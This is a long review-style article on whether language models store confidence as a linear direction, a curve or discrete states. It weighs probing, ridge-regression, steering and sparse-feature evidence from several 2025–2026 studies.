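# Is a Language Model's Uncertainty Stored as a Direction, a Curve or a Set of Discrete States?

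## What counts as confidence in a model, and three ways it could be stored

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its confidence in an answer is its estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. Developers want access to this estimate because models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A system with a usable measure of confidence can decline to answer, look something up or ask the user what they meant.

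Part of a model's confidence shows in its output, in the probabilities it assigns and in what it writes about how sure it is. Researchers also look for it in the vectors the model computes while answering. Most assume that it varies along one straight direction, with unsure answers towards one end and sure ones towards the other. It could also follow a curve, perhaps one that needs several dimensions, or the model could have a few distinct confidence states with nothing in between. No study appears to have settled which of these is right.

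### Reading a model from the inside

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, describe the step from one layer to the next in a form that simplifies to:

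h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

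Results depend heavily on which layer and token position a researcher picks. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a question with the model's own answer and asked it to rate that answer. Altering activations at the line break straight after the answer changed the rating most at layers 21 to 25, while altering them at the colon just before the rating had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. Altering them one token after the line break had no effect.

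A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from an activation h. It computes w·h + b, so its prediction depends only on how far h lies along the direction of the weights w. Researchers often grade a probe, or any other score, by its AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive example (such as a correct answer) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Liang and colleagues note that a constant score equal to a model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

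A probe can show that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations during a run and observe how the output changes, a method called steering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took Gemma's mean activation on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted its mean activation on 25 where it was not. They then added a multiple of the resulting vector v, so that an activation r became r + αv. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in correctness.

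### Where uncertainty methods look

The survey by Liang and colleagues groups existing methods by where in the computation they take their signal. Some use the separate outputs that attention and feed-forward components write into the residual stream. Others use the activation itself, the token probabilities, or the meanings of the finished answers. Each stage determines the next, which keeps only part of the information. For example, multiplying an activation by a positive number leaves the token probabilities unchanged because the model normalises the vector before the unembedding.

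The same paper tests how much the loss matters with probes that predict whether an answer was correct, first from features of the sampled meanings alone, then with token probabilities added, then with activations added as well. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the AUC rose from 0.871 to 0.884 to 0.908. Adding activations raised it from 0.929 to 0.965 on PopQA, another set of factual questions, but only from 0.803 to 0.807 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Activations helped most on errors that the model made with high confidence. These gains are modest. Some of the probes also had a hidden layer, so the figures do not show how much a purely linear probe could extract.

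Of the 41 activation-based methods in the survey, 34 estimate a quantity that researchers define from the model's output, using either the token probabilities or the meaning of the answers. What researchers find in the activations with these methods therefore depends heavily on which output measure they choose.

### Four measures of confidence

The simplest measure is token probability, the probability that the model gives to its answer or to the token that carries it. A related measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Raw values often need adjusting. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues divided the scores by 4.1 before the softmax, which flattened the probabilities so that they matched the share of correct answers more closely. The adjustment could not change the AUC of 0.90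 because it kept the same ranking of the questions by confidence.

Token probabilities work less well for free-form answers. A model may spread its probability over "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" even when it has no doubt about the city. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the usual remedy, semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers to one question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a separate language-inference model judges that each entails the other. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, the probability of a group is its share of the samples. If ten samples give one city seven times, a second twice and a third once, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same, and about 2.30 if all ten had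 different meanings. An earlier version instead weights each group by the probabilities of its answers.

Stated confidence is the number or verbal class a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. In the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, each model saw the question and its own answer again and chose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. P(True) combines self-assessment with token probability. Researchers ask the model whether its answer is true and take the probability of the token "True" as its confidence.

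The last measure, sampled accuracy, is the share of repeated runs in which the model answers correctly. Unlike the other measures, it requires an answer key. The abstention study computed it for GPT-4o from 20 runs per question, shuffling the answer options between runs, and used it to measure the question's difficulty. Difficulty was a poor stand-in for confidence. When the researchers let GPT-4o decline to answer, token probability accounted for its choices much better than difficulty did (a pseudo-R² of 0.106 against 0.019, where higher means a better fit).

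Correctness is a separate property, which depends on whether the answer matches the facts. It is easily confused with confidence because uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers have to test their measures against something else. Of the 159 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 use correctness. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may pick up confidence, but it may equally pick up anything else that correlates with being right, such as a familiar topic.

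### A question on which the measures disagree

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty methods measure how consistent a model's answers are but not whether they are correct. Their talk slides give the example of a model that answers "Sydney" every time it is asked "What is the capital of Australia?", although the capital is Canberra.

If the samples are random draws from the model's own distribution, such unanimity means that "Sydney" has a probability close to 1. Semantic entropy and sampled accuracy are both 0, which is the most confident value for entropy and the least confident for accuracy. Stated confidence could be high or low, depending on how the model rates its answer when shown it again. Ranking questions by semantic entropy therefore puts this one among the most confident, while ranking them by sampled accuracy puts it at the bottom. A researcher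 who averages activations over the most confident questions would average a different set depending on which of these two rankings they used.

Popular misconceptions are an extreme case, but the measures also disagree on other questions. Chen and colleagues used each of several measures to list the 10% of questions in the QASC dataset on which Qwen2.5-32B was most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) had a Jaccard similarity (the questions on both lists divided by the questions on either) of 0.080, which means they shared about 15% of their questions. Two lists drawn at random would share 10%. The best-matched pair, P(True) and a measure based on how similar the sampled answers are to one another, shared about 37%. This is only one model on one dataset, but it is enough reason to doubt that a result found with one measure holds for another until someone checks.

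Activations can also indicate a different level of confidence from all the output measures. Liang and colleagues give the example of a maths question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its activation lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the best linear probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains tested. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because only they had training data, but it still suggests that activations hold information about confidence that the model doesn't state.

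### Three hypotheses about the activation

Let h be an activation from a fixed layer and position, and let c be a measure of confidence. Across questions, h varies for many reasons, mostly related to topic and wording. The hypotheses concern only how h depends on c.

- **Linear code.** The mean of h given c is m + c·v, where m is a fixed starting point and v a fixed direction. Each equal rise in confidence moves the mean by the same amount the same way.
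- **Curved code.** The mean of h given c is g(c), where g is a smooth path that bends. An arc is the simplest example. The midpoint of the straight line between its two ends lies off the path, so halfway between the "sure" and "unsure" averages there may be no activation that the model would normally produce.
- **Discrete code.** Each h comes from one of K groups, and c affects only which group. Once the group is known, c gives no further information about where h lies.

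In all three, c is a single number. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* because one score merges different kinds of doubt, such as doubt about what the user wants or whether the evidence is sound. If they are right, a path that looks curved might partly reflect a changing mixture of doubts.

Measuring c as a log probability instead of a probability changes how fast the mean moves along v, but the path stays straight. The main claim of a linear code is that the path is straight, and equal steps in c move the mean equal distances only on a suitable scale.

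Averages alone cannot decide between the hypotheses. Under a discrete code with two groups, whose centroids (mean activations) are μ₁ and μ₂, let p(c) be the chance that a question with confidence c falls in the second group. The mean of h given c is then

μ₁ + p(c)·(μ₂ − μ₁)

which is a straight line. If p(c) rises evenly with c, the formula is identical to that of the linear code, with v proportional to μ₂ − μ₁. With three groups the mean can move around inside a triangle and imitate a curve. The difference lies in the individual activations. At middling confidence a linear code puts them around the middle of the line, whereas two well-separated groups leave the middle nearly empty and put some questions at each end.

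### Non-linear and categorical are different claims

A linear probe can separate discrete states, so its success is not evidence against them. Two compact groups of activations are about the easiest case for such a probe, because a flat boundary halfway between them separates the two, and the AUC for telling one from the other can reach 1. "Non-linear" describes the shape of the path or boundary, while "categorical" describes whether there is grading between and within the groups. Three states at the corners of a triangle are both, two states are categorical only, and a smooth arc is non-linear only. A linear probe can also work well on a gentle arc, because the arc keeps advancing in some direction and the probe can rank examples along it.

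A code may also be continuous but compressed near a few values. Suppose the mean activation at confidence c is m + s(c)·v, where s is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−20(c − 0.5))). Going from a confidence of 0.4 to 0.6 moves the mean by 76% of the length of v, but going from 0.7 to 0.9 moves it by less than 2%. Most activations would cluster near the two ends and look like two discrete states. Position within each cluster would still depend on confidence, but ordinary variation between questions could easily hide a shift of 2%.

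A model that must choose among ten confidence classes will give ten kinds of answer even if the underlying quantity varies smoothly, so a categorical output does not imply a categorical activation.

### Clustering answers and clustering activations

The word "clustering" has two uses in this literature. To compute semantic entropy, researchers group several answers to one question by meaning and get a single uncertainty score for that question. To test for a discrete code, they group activations, usually from many questions, and check whether the groups correspond to levels of confidence. Neither result implies the other. For example, a model could give answers with five different meanings while its activations vary smoothly with confidence. Researchers can combine the two methods by using the semantic entropy score as the measure c when they test for a discrete code, much as *Semantic Entropy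 Probes* uses semantic entropy as the training target for probes on activations.

Chen and colleagues count semantic entropy as explicit clustering. They also count P(True) as clustering, because answers with high and low P(True) lie apart in a plot of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's activations. A linear encoding would produce the same separation if few answers had intermediate values.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how much the results of grouping activations depend on the method. The researchers averaged the layer-15 activations of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b over each sentence of its reasoning, which gave one vector of 2,880 numbers per sentence. K-means, which assigns every point to one of a preset number of groups, divided the sentences into the 12 groups the researchers had specified. HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and may leave others out,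 left 77.1% of the sentences ungrouped.

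## The case for a single direction

If a model stores confidence linearly, one direction in its activations should predict that confidence. The direction should still predict confidence on questions from other datasets, and adding it to the activations should raise or lower the model's stated confidence. Several groups report directions with some or all of these properties, mostly on factual questions.

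### Two ways to find the direction

The simpler method is a difference of means. A researcher ranks examples by some confidence measure, averages the activations of the most and the least confident ones, and subtracts:

w = μ_high − μ_low

The score of a new activation h is its distance along w from the midpoint between the two centroids:

score(h) = (h − ½(μ_high + μ_low))·w / ‖w‖

The other common method, ridge regression, can use a graded target instead of two groups. Given activations h_i with confidence values c_i, it finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

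Σ (c_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression on thousands of dimensions would mostly fit noise. Researchers usually report R², the share of the variance in c that the predictions explain on held-out examples. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect.

As λ grows, the ridge direction approaches that of Σ (h_i − h̄)(c_i − c̄), where h̄ and c̄ are the averages of h_i and c_i. If c only takes the values 0 and 1, this sum points in the same direction as the difference of means. With a smaller λ, ridge gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to c, so the two methods can give quite different directions on the same data.

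### How well one direction predicts confidence

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the difference of means to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model answered, in six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Directions computed from TriviaQA questions reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 on other TriviaQA questions. The same directions reached 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.68 to 0.83 on questions about when a notable person was born.

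To test whether the direction only detects questions that look easy, the researchers trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers beat the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but did worse on cities and birth years for all six. The results on cities and birth years suggest that the activations contain information about what the particular model can answer, beyond what the wording of the question reveals.

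The TriviaQA directions worked on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" (0.78 to 0.86) but were close to chance on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems (0.50 to 0.60). Directions trained on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the activations contained relevant information along a different direction. The directions from the smaller datasets were also mostly orthogonal to one another, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that some reflect cues specific to one dataset. In these models, the evidence for a shared direction therefore covers factual recall and simple sums but not multi-step reasoning.

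These directions come from labels of whether each answer was correct, not how confident the model was. The best evidence that they also track confidence is that some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format, and those questions lay further towards the low end than questions the model tried and got wrong. The training labels counted both as incorrect, so the method wasn't trained to separate them. Some of the highest-scoring wrong answers were also near misses, such as 1961 for the birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, which the answer key gives as 1962.

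In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question 50 times. Using prompts that never mentioned confidence, they trained a ridge regression to predict a graded target, the share of the model's answers that were correct. Positions along the resulting direction correlated with this accuracy at 0.80. On test questions, R² reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, though the directions for the two were almost perpendicular.

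In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues ran ridge regressions on 3,000 TriviaQA questions, with the midpoint of the model's chosen confidence class as the target. They report two quite different figures for the line break straight after the answer:

- **R² of about 0.75.** This comes from a plain regression of stated confidence on activations. At the colon just before the answer, the same analysis gave only about 0.2.
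- **38.0% of variance.** This is what activations at layer 40 added to a regression that already contained token probabilities. The researchers summarised the log-probabilities of the answer tokens in six ways (such as their mean and minimum), and all six together explained only 10.0%.

The second analysis implies that probabilities and activations together explained about 48%, well short of 75%. The most likely reason is the penalty λ, which the researchers fixed at 1 in the second analysis but tuned in the first on data from the colon before the answer. With either figure, Gemma's stated confidence depends on much more than the probabilities of the tokens in its answer.

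### What happens when researchers add the direction

The same probes also decoded stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering there had no effect, so the case for a linear code relies heavily on the steering results.

Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vector as in the abstention study, this time from 25 questions that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance". They scaled the vector to 3% of the typical length of an activation and multiplied it by 2 or 5. They tested it on 200 questions, half from the three highest confidence classes and half from the three lowest. Adding the vector at the line break raised stated confidence from an average of 0.55, and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The request for a rating came later in the prompt, so Gemma had represented something about its confidence before processing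 that request.

The researchers also swapped whole activations between questions. Replacing the line-break activation of 400 high-confidence questions with that of a low-confidence question lowered Gemma's ratings, and the reverse swap raised them. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects, so inserting another question's activation does not by itself explain the change. This is strong evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rating, but it doesn't favor a linear code in particular, because a swap replaces the entire vector and would work just as well if confidence lay on a curve or in a few discrete states.

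Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied how much doubt a model's wording expresses, such as the difference between "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" and "Bournemouth". They had Llama 3.1 70B score the doubt in several sampled answers to each question. The direction was the difference between a model's mean activations on the questions with the highest average scores and on those with the lowest. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, directions from three question sets had high cosine similarity from the middle layers onwards. Adding more of the direction made the models' answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The direction from TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two sets.

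Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make Llama 3.1 8B sound less sure on questions where its sampled answers disagreed in meaning. On the question set NQ-Open, confidently wrong answers fell from 40.2% to 26.2%. Adding a random vector at the same strength reduced them only to 35.2%. On TriviaQA, the direction reduced them from 23.3% to 19.0%, but the random vector achieved most of that reduction, bringing them to 20.1%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from simply disturbing the model.

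Miao and Ungar built their steering vector from contrasts within each question. They asked for a confidence rating under 11 different instructions, and for each question q they compared the runs in which the model gave a rating above 75% with those in which it gave one below 25%:

v = average over q of [mean h (high-rating runs) − mean h (low-rating runs)]

Both sides of the contrast contain the same question, so its topic and difficulty cancel out, but the difference between the instructions remains. One instruction told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to give ratings below 20 for most problems, while another told it to trust its reasoning. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious rather than the model's estimate of whether it is right.

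The table gives the mean stated confidence (in %) that Miao and Ungar measured at seven steering strengths. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are base models, which have not had instruction tuning, and their figures are for the mathematics benchmark MATH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, and the researchers steered it with the vector from its base version.

| Steering strength | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
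|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 51.4 | 39.2 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 85.8 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 64.7 | 87.8 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 94.4 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 95.8 |

The base Llama model's confidence rose by 8 to 16 points at every step, which is close to what a linear code predicts. Mistral's confidence did not change from 0 to 0.25 and then jumped by 24 points. The instruction-tuned Llama's jumped by 47 points between −0.50 and −0.25. Some flattening at the top is unsurprising because ratings cannot exceed 100%, and a linear code with an S-shaped output could produce a steep section lower down. But "approximately linear", Miao and Ungar's description of their base models, fits some models much better than others.

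The vector from MATH also transferred to other subjects. Across the same range of strengths, it moved Llama's stated confidence on MMLU from 3.6% to 76.2%, but Qwen's only from 58.3% to 68.8%.

### What two extremes leave open

Subtracting one mean activation from another always gives a single vector, whether the model stores uncertainty as a direction, a curve or a set of discrete states. The vector joins the two ends of a curve, or two groups of activations if the states are discrete. In all three cases, steering along it can move the model from one end towards the other. Kumaran and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both derived their vectors from the ends of the confidence range, so the vectors contain no information about where activations of intermediate confidence lie.

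Plots of the same examples have this problem too. Ji and colleagues projected their most and least doubtful questions onto two dimensions and found two distinct clusters from the middle layers onwards. They took this as strong evidence of a meaningful linear direction, but someone else might take it as evidence of two states. The plot doesn't favour either conclusion because the researchers left out the questions in between. Any encoding that separates high from low confidence clearly enough should produce two clusters.

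In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's activation at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. They write that this average does not encode medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre". This claim fits badly with a linear code, under which the average should encode medium confidence because the midpoint of two points on a straight line is also on the line. However, they made the claim to explain their method, not to report a finding. They measured how often the replacement changed the rating and how far it weakened the model's preference for its original rating, neither of which shows whether the ratings moved towards the middle of the scale.

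Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also argue for linearity on the grounds that their method needs very little data. About 160 questions gave robust performance, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. They argue that a complex, highly non-linear code would probably have needed more. This may be evidence against such a code, but not against two compact groups. The difference of means needs few examples whenever the two centroids are far apart compared with the spread around them, which could easily be true of discrete states.

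High probe accuracy has the same limitation, since two compact groups are also easy for a linear probe to separate.

### Confidence or something broader

The direction may also represent something more general than confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks stated confidence, without using confidence labels to find it. They started from 300 synthetic conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for editing a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first new paragraph after the model had worked out the rule, they located the token at which the text satisfied the rule. The value axis is the mean activation after that token minus the mean before it, averaged over conversations.

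Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen whether its own answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Activations just before the reply lay higher on the axis when Qwen usually replied "yes" than when it usually replied "no" (AUC above 0.75). Steering upwards made "yes" more common when the question was whether the answer was correct, but less common when the question was whether it was incorrect, so the vector does not simply favour one word.

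Steering upwards changed more than Qwen's ratings. The model became less likely to stop and reconsider during a solution, and it wrote code with fewer comments. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over others in a list. The preferred word then scored higher on the axis. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, these models also wrote shorter code with fewer comments.

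A learned preference for "grapefruit" is unrelated to whether a program is correct. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of whether the current approach will achieve the model's goal. If they are right, confidence in an answer could be a special case of this estimate, and a researcher who contrasts confident with unconfident answers may recover some of the broader quantity. A vector that raises stated confidence could then work by making the model more inclined to continue with its current approach.

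This result is not decisive evidence against a confidence direction, because when the only task is to answer a question, the chance that the approach will succeed is nearly the same as the chance that the answer is correct. The result also comes from a single model, which was not used in the steering studies above. A useful first check would be to measure the angle between the value axis and a difference-of-means direction for stated confidence in the same model, then test whether either still predicts confidence after the other is removed.

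### How much the graded results add

Defenders of the linear view can reply that the evidence covers more than the two extremes of confidence. Ridge regression uses the whole range of confidence values, and stronger steering generally produces larger changes. A linear code predicts both results, but a curved or discrete code can often produce them too.

If confidence values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a regression probe could reach an R² of 0.75 even if the model had only two states, one for values below 0.5 and one for values above. The best possible probe would predict 0.25 for the first state and 0.75 for the second. The variance of those predictions is 1/16 and the variance of confidence is 1/12, which gives an R² of 0.75. With K equally large states, the highest possible R² is 1 − 1/K², or 0.89 for three states.

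The R² of about 0.75 for Gemma is therefore compatible with a discrete code. The 0.85 that Miao and Ungar found for stated confidence would rule out two equal states if the ratings were evenly spread, but not three. These limits depend on the distribution of ratings. If most ratings are close to either 10% or 90%, two states can give an R² near 1. Gemma's ratings leaned towards the high classes, so the limits for evenly spread ratings apply only roughly.

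Regression is even worse at detecting a curve. Suppose the mean activation moves around a semicircle at a constant rate as confidence rises from 0 to 1, so its direction of travel has reversed by the end. With evenly spread confidence values and no noise, a linear probe still explains 98.6% of the variance, because position along the straight line between the two ends rises steadily with confidence.

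Graded steering effects have a different weakness, which is that researchers usually report averages. Imagine that every question is in either a low state or a high state, and that question i switches from low to high once the steering strength α passes its own threshold t_i. The average rating is then

r_low + F(α)·(r_high − r_low)

where r_low and r_high are the ratings that go with the two states and F(α) is the share of questions whose threshold is below α. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the average rises in a straight line even though no single question ever has an intermediate rating. Miao and Ungar also sampled their ratings at random from the model's output distribution, which could smooth out a jump within a single question.

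Ji and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of mixing happens in practice. Before steering, the models rarely gave an answer that expressed doubt without refusing. After steering Llama 3.1 8B on the question set PopQA, refusals rose from 42.8% to 55.8%, while wrong answers that expressed doubt without refusing made up only 1.6% of the total. Most of the added doubt seems to have come from questions that switched to a refusal. On NQ-Open, wrong answers of this kind reached 6.5% and refusals rose by 10.5 points, so the model did sometimes express intermediate doubt. Neither result directly shows whether the activations themselves are graded, because the choice between answering and refusing could add its own threshold.

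The size of the added vector also matters, because a smooth response to large additions may reflect how later layers handle unusual inputs more than how the model normally stores confidence. Miao and Ungar scaled their vector to the average length of an activation, so a strength of 0.75 adds a vector three-quarters as long as a typical activation. Kumaran and colleagues added at most 15% of an activation's length in their main tests and compared the results with natural variation at layer 25. With the multiplier of 2, steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals, within the range they found between ordinary questions (0.998 to 1.000 for the middle 90% of pairs). With the multiplier of 5, the similarity fell to between 0.992 and 0.994, outside that range.

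The graded results make a set of unordered states less likely, because activations further along the direction tend to go with higher confidence, and pushing the model further along it tends to raise its ratings. They don't show whether the path between the extremes is straight or whether activations normally lie on it. A better test would be to find the direction using only the most and least confident questions, then project the activations for the questions in between onto it. If the code is linear, these activations should lie around the middle and move steadily along the direction as confidence rises, even within a narrow range of confidence. If the code has two states, each activation should lie near one end or the other, and only the share at each end should change with confidence.

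## The case for a curve or several dimensions

Activations for middling confidence may lie on a curve between the two extremes rather than on a straight line. Confidence could also require several directions, because a model can be unsure for different reasons. Or the model could store a probability for each of several alternatives, so that its confidence depends on how much more probable one is than the rest. Confidence can vary smoothly in all of these representations. Most of the evidence for them comes from quantities that are easier to control than confidence, such as the average of a list of numbers or the length of a line of text.

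### A belief that follows a curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities give a full forecast of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast closely matched the normal distribution. The prompt never stated μ or σ, so the model must have inferred them.

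In one set of lists, the researchers varied μ from 300 to 700 and kept σ at 100. In the other, they varied σ from 20 to 200 and kept μ at 500. They recorded activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number, and plotted them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most. At layer 14, the activations from each set formed a smooth curve with a substantial bend.

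The curve for σ is the closest to a representation of confidence. The entropy of a normal distribution is log σ plus a constant, so next-token entropy rises along the curve as σ increases. But this uncertainty comes from the randomness of a draw, which no amount of knowledge could remove, rather than from doubt about whether an answer is right.

The task itself hardly requires a bend. For a normal distribution,

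log p(x) = μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + a term that is the same for every x

and the softmax ignores the last term. If σ is fixed, the token scores for a perfect forecast therefore move along a straight line as μ rises. A nearly straight path in the activations could in principle have produced the right forecasts, so the bend tells us something about this model.

Sarfati and colleagues then compared two ways of steering last-layer activations from μ = 300 to μ = 500. The first added a multiple of the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300. Under a linear code, adding half of that difference should give the normal forecast for 500. But when the forecast's mean reached 500, its spread was far too large. The second method moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the centroids for the values in between. The mean reached 500 and the spread stayed close to 100.

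The curve had an unfair advantage because the researchers fitted it to activations from the intermediate values, including the target. Even so, the two methods would have agreed if the centroids were evenly spaced along a straight line. A vector meant to change the model's estimate of the mean also made its forecast less certain, a side effect that matters for work on confidence. The researchers didn't report the same comparison for σ, so it's unclear whether steering along the entropy curve would work better than steering in a straight line.

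The model does not always follow the curve when its forecast changes. In another test, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. The forecast's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model passed through a period of high uncertainty instead of moving through the forecasts for 400, 500 and 600.

### How a smooth curve can look like ten separate features

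The clearest example of a curved code is Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how this Anthropic model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break.

They began with sparse features. Researchers find these by training a second network to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a dictionary, which in this case had 10 million entries. Ten features responded to the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and features for longer lines covered wider ranges. From these features alone, one might conclude that the model sorts lines into ten length categories.

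Gurnee and colleagues computed the mean layer-2 activation for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 means. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance, and within them the means formed one continuous, twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three dimensions. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's vector. At most counts, two neighbouring features are active together, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between them.

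The model also uses this curve. For a 42-character line, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for the true count and added the mean for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

A smooth code for confidence could also produce one feature for "quite unsure" and another for "almost certain", so finding both would not be evidence of discrete states. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call it tiling when features each cover part of a smooth shape. In their tests on artificial data with known shapes, how the features divided a shape depended on how many could be active at once. They also argue that retraining the dictionary from a different starting point can produce a different but equally valid division. Gurnee and colleagues found similar features in dictionaries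 of different sizes, so not every division is arbitrary. How the features behave between their peaks is more useful evidence. With a smooth code, neighbouring features should overlap, one weakening gradually as the next strengthens, while with discrete states one should switch off as the next switches on.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise. A single dimension leaves too little room to keep 150 counts distinct, and giving each count its own dimension would be wasteful. A curve that winds through only a few dimensions still keeps nearby counts apart. This argument is weaker for confidence, because few tasks require a model to distinguish a confidence of 71% from one of 72%, whereas a single character can determine whether a word fits on a line.

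They also suggest that the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count, while the length of the activation within the six dimensions gives its confidence in that estimate. This is an interpretation, and they don't report a test of it in their account of the curve. If it is right, the direction in which confidence increases depends on the estimated count, so no single direction would work for every count.

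### Other ordered quantities

Some ordered quantities have a less clear shape. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for curves in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They computed the mean activation for each value of several quantities and counted the PCA dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance between the means.

| Quantity | Dimensions needed |
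|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column of a table | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 2 to 3 |
| Row of a table | 1 to 4 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 4 to 5 |

They describe brackets and table columns as repeating the curved result for character counts. But if one dimension explains over 90% of the variance, the means lie close to a straight line, unlike the character-count curve, which needs six dimensions. The bracket means may not even be spread along that line by depth. In the smaller Gemma model, the mean activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, with depth 0 far from the rest. A single outlier can produce a dominant first dimension, and this pattern looks more like a distinction between being outside and inside brackets.

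Number size shows the opposite problem. A linear probe predicted it moderately well on new text (R² of 0.54 to 0.69 at the best layer), but the mean activations followed no clear order in the PCA plot. Bassi and Tomar also note that means can hide separate groups among the individual activations. Their results are a reason not to assume that confidence forms a simple curve just because it can be ordered from low to high.

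### Why a curve can pass a linear test

The main objection to a curved confidence code is that non-linear classifiers add little when researchers use activations to predict whether an answer is correct. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for example, reports no gain from them. One might expect them to do better if the code were curved, because they can follow a curve.

A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the curve representing it bends sharply. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the underlying curve twists through six dimensions. The probe can give each dimension its own weight, so the bends can cancel out when the dimensions are added together. For the semicircle in the previous section, with coordinates (cos πc, sin πc), a linear probe explains 98.6% of the variance in c. Adding the coordinates cos 3πc and sin 3πc makes the path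 bend much more sharply, but the best linear probe then explains 99.8%.

Curvature matters even less for predicting correctness. A linear probe already ranks every confidence level on the semicircle correctly, so no classifier based on position along the curve could reach a higher AUC. A non-linear classifier would do better only if the curve doubled back so far that no flat boundary could separate its low-confidence part from its high-confidence part.

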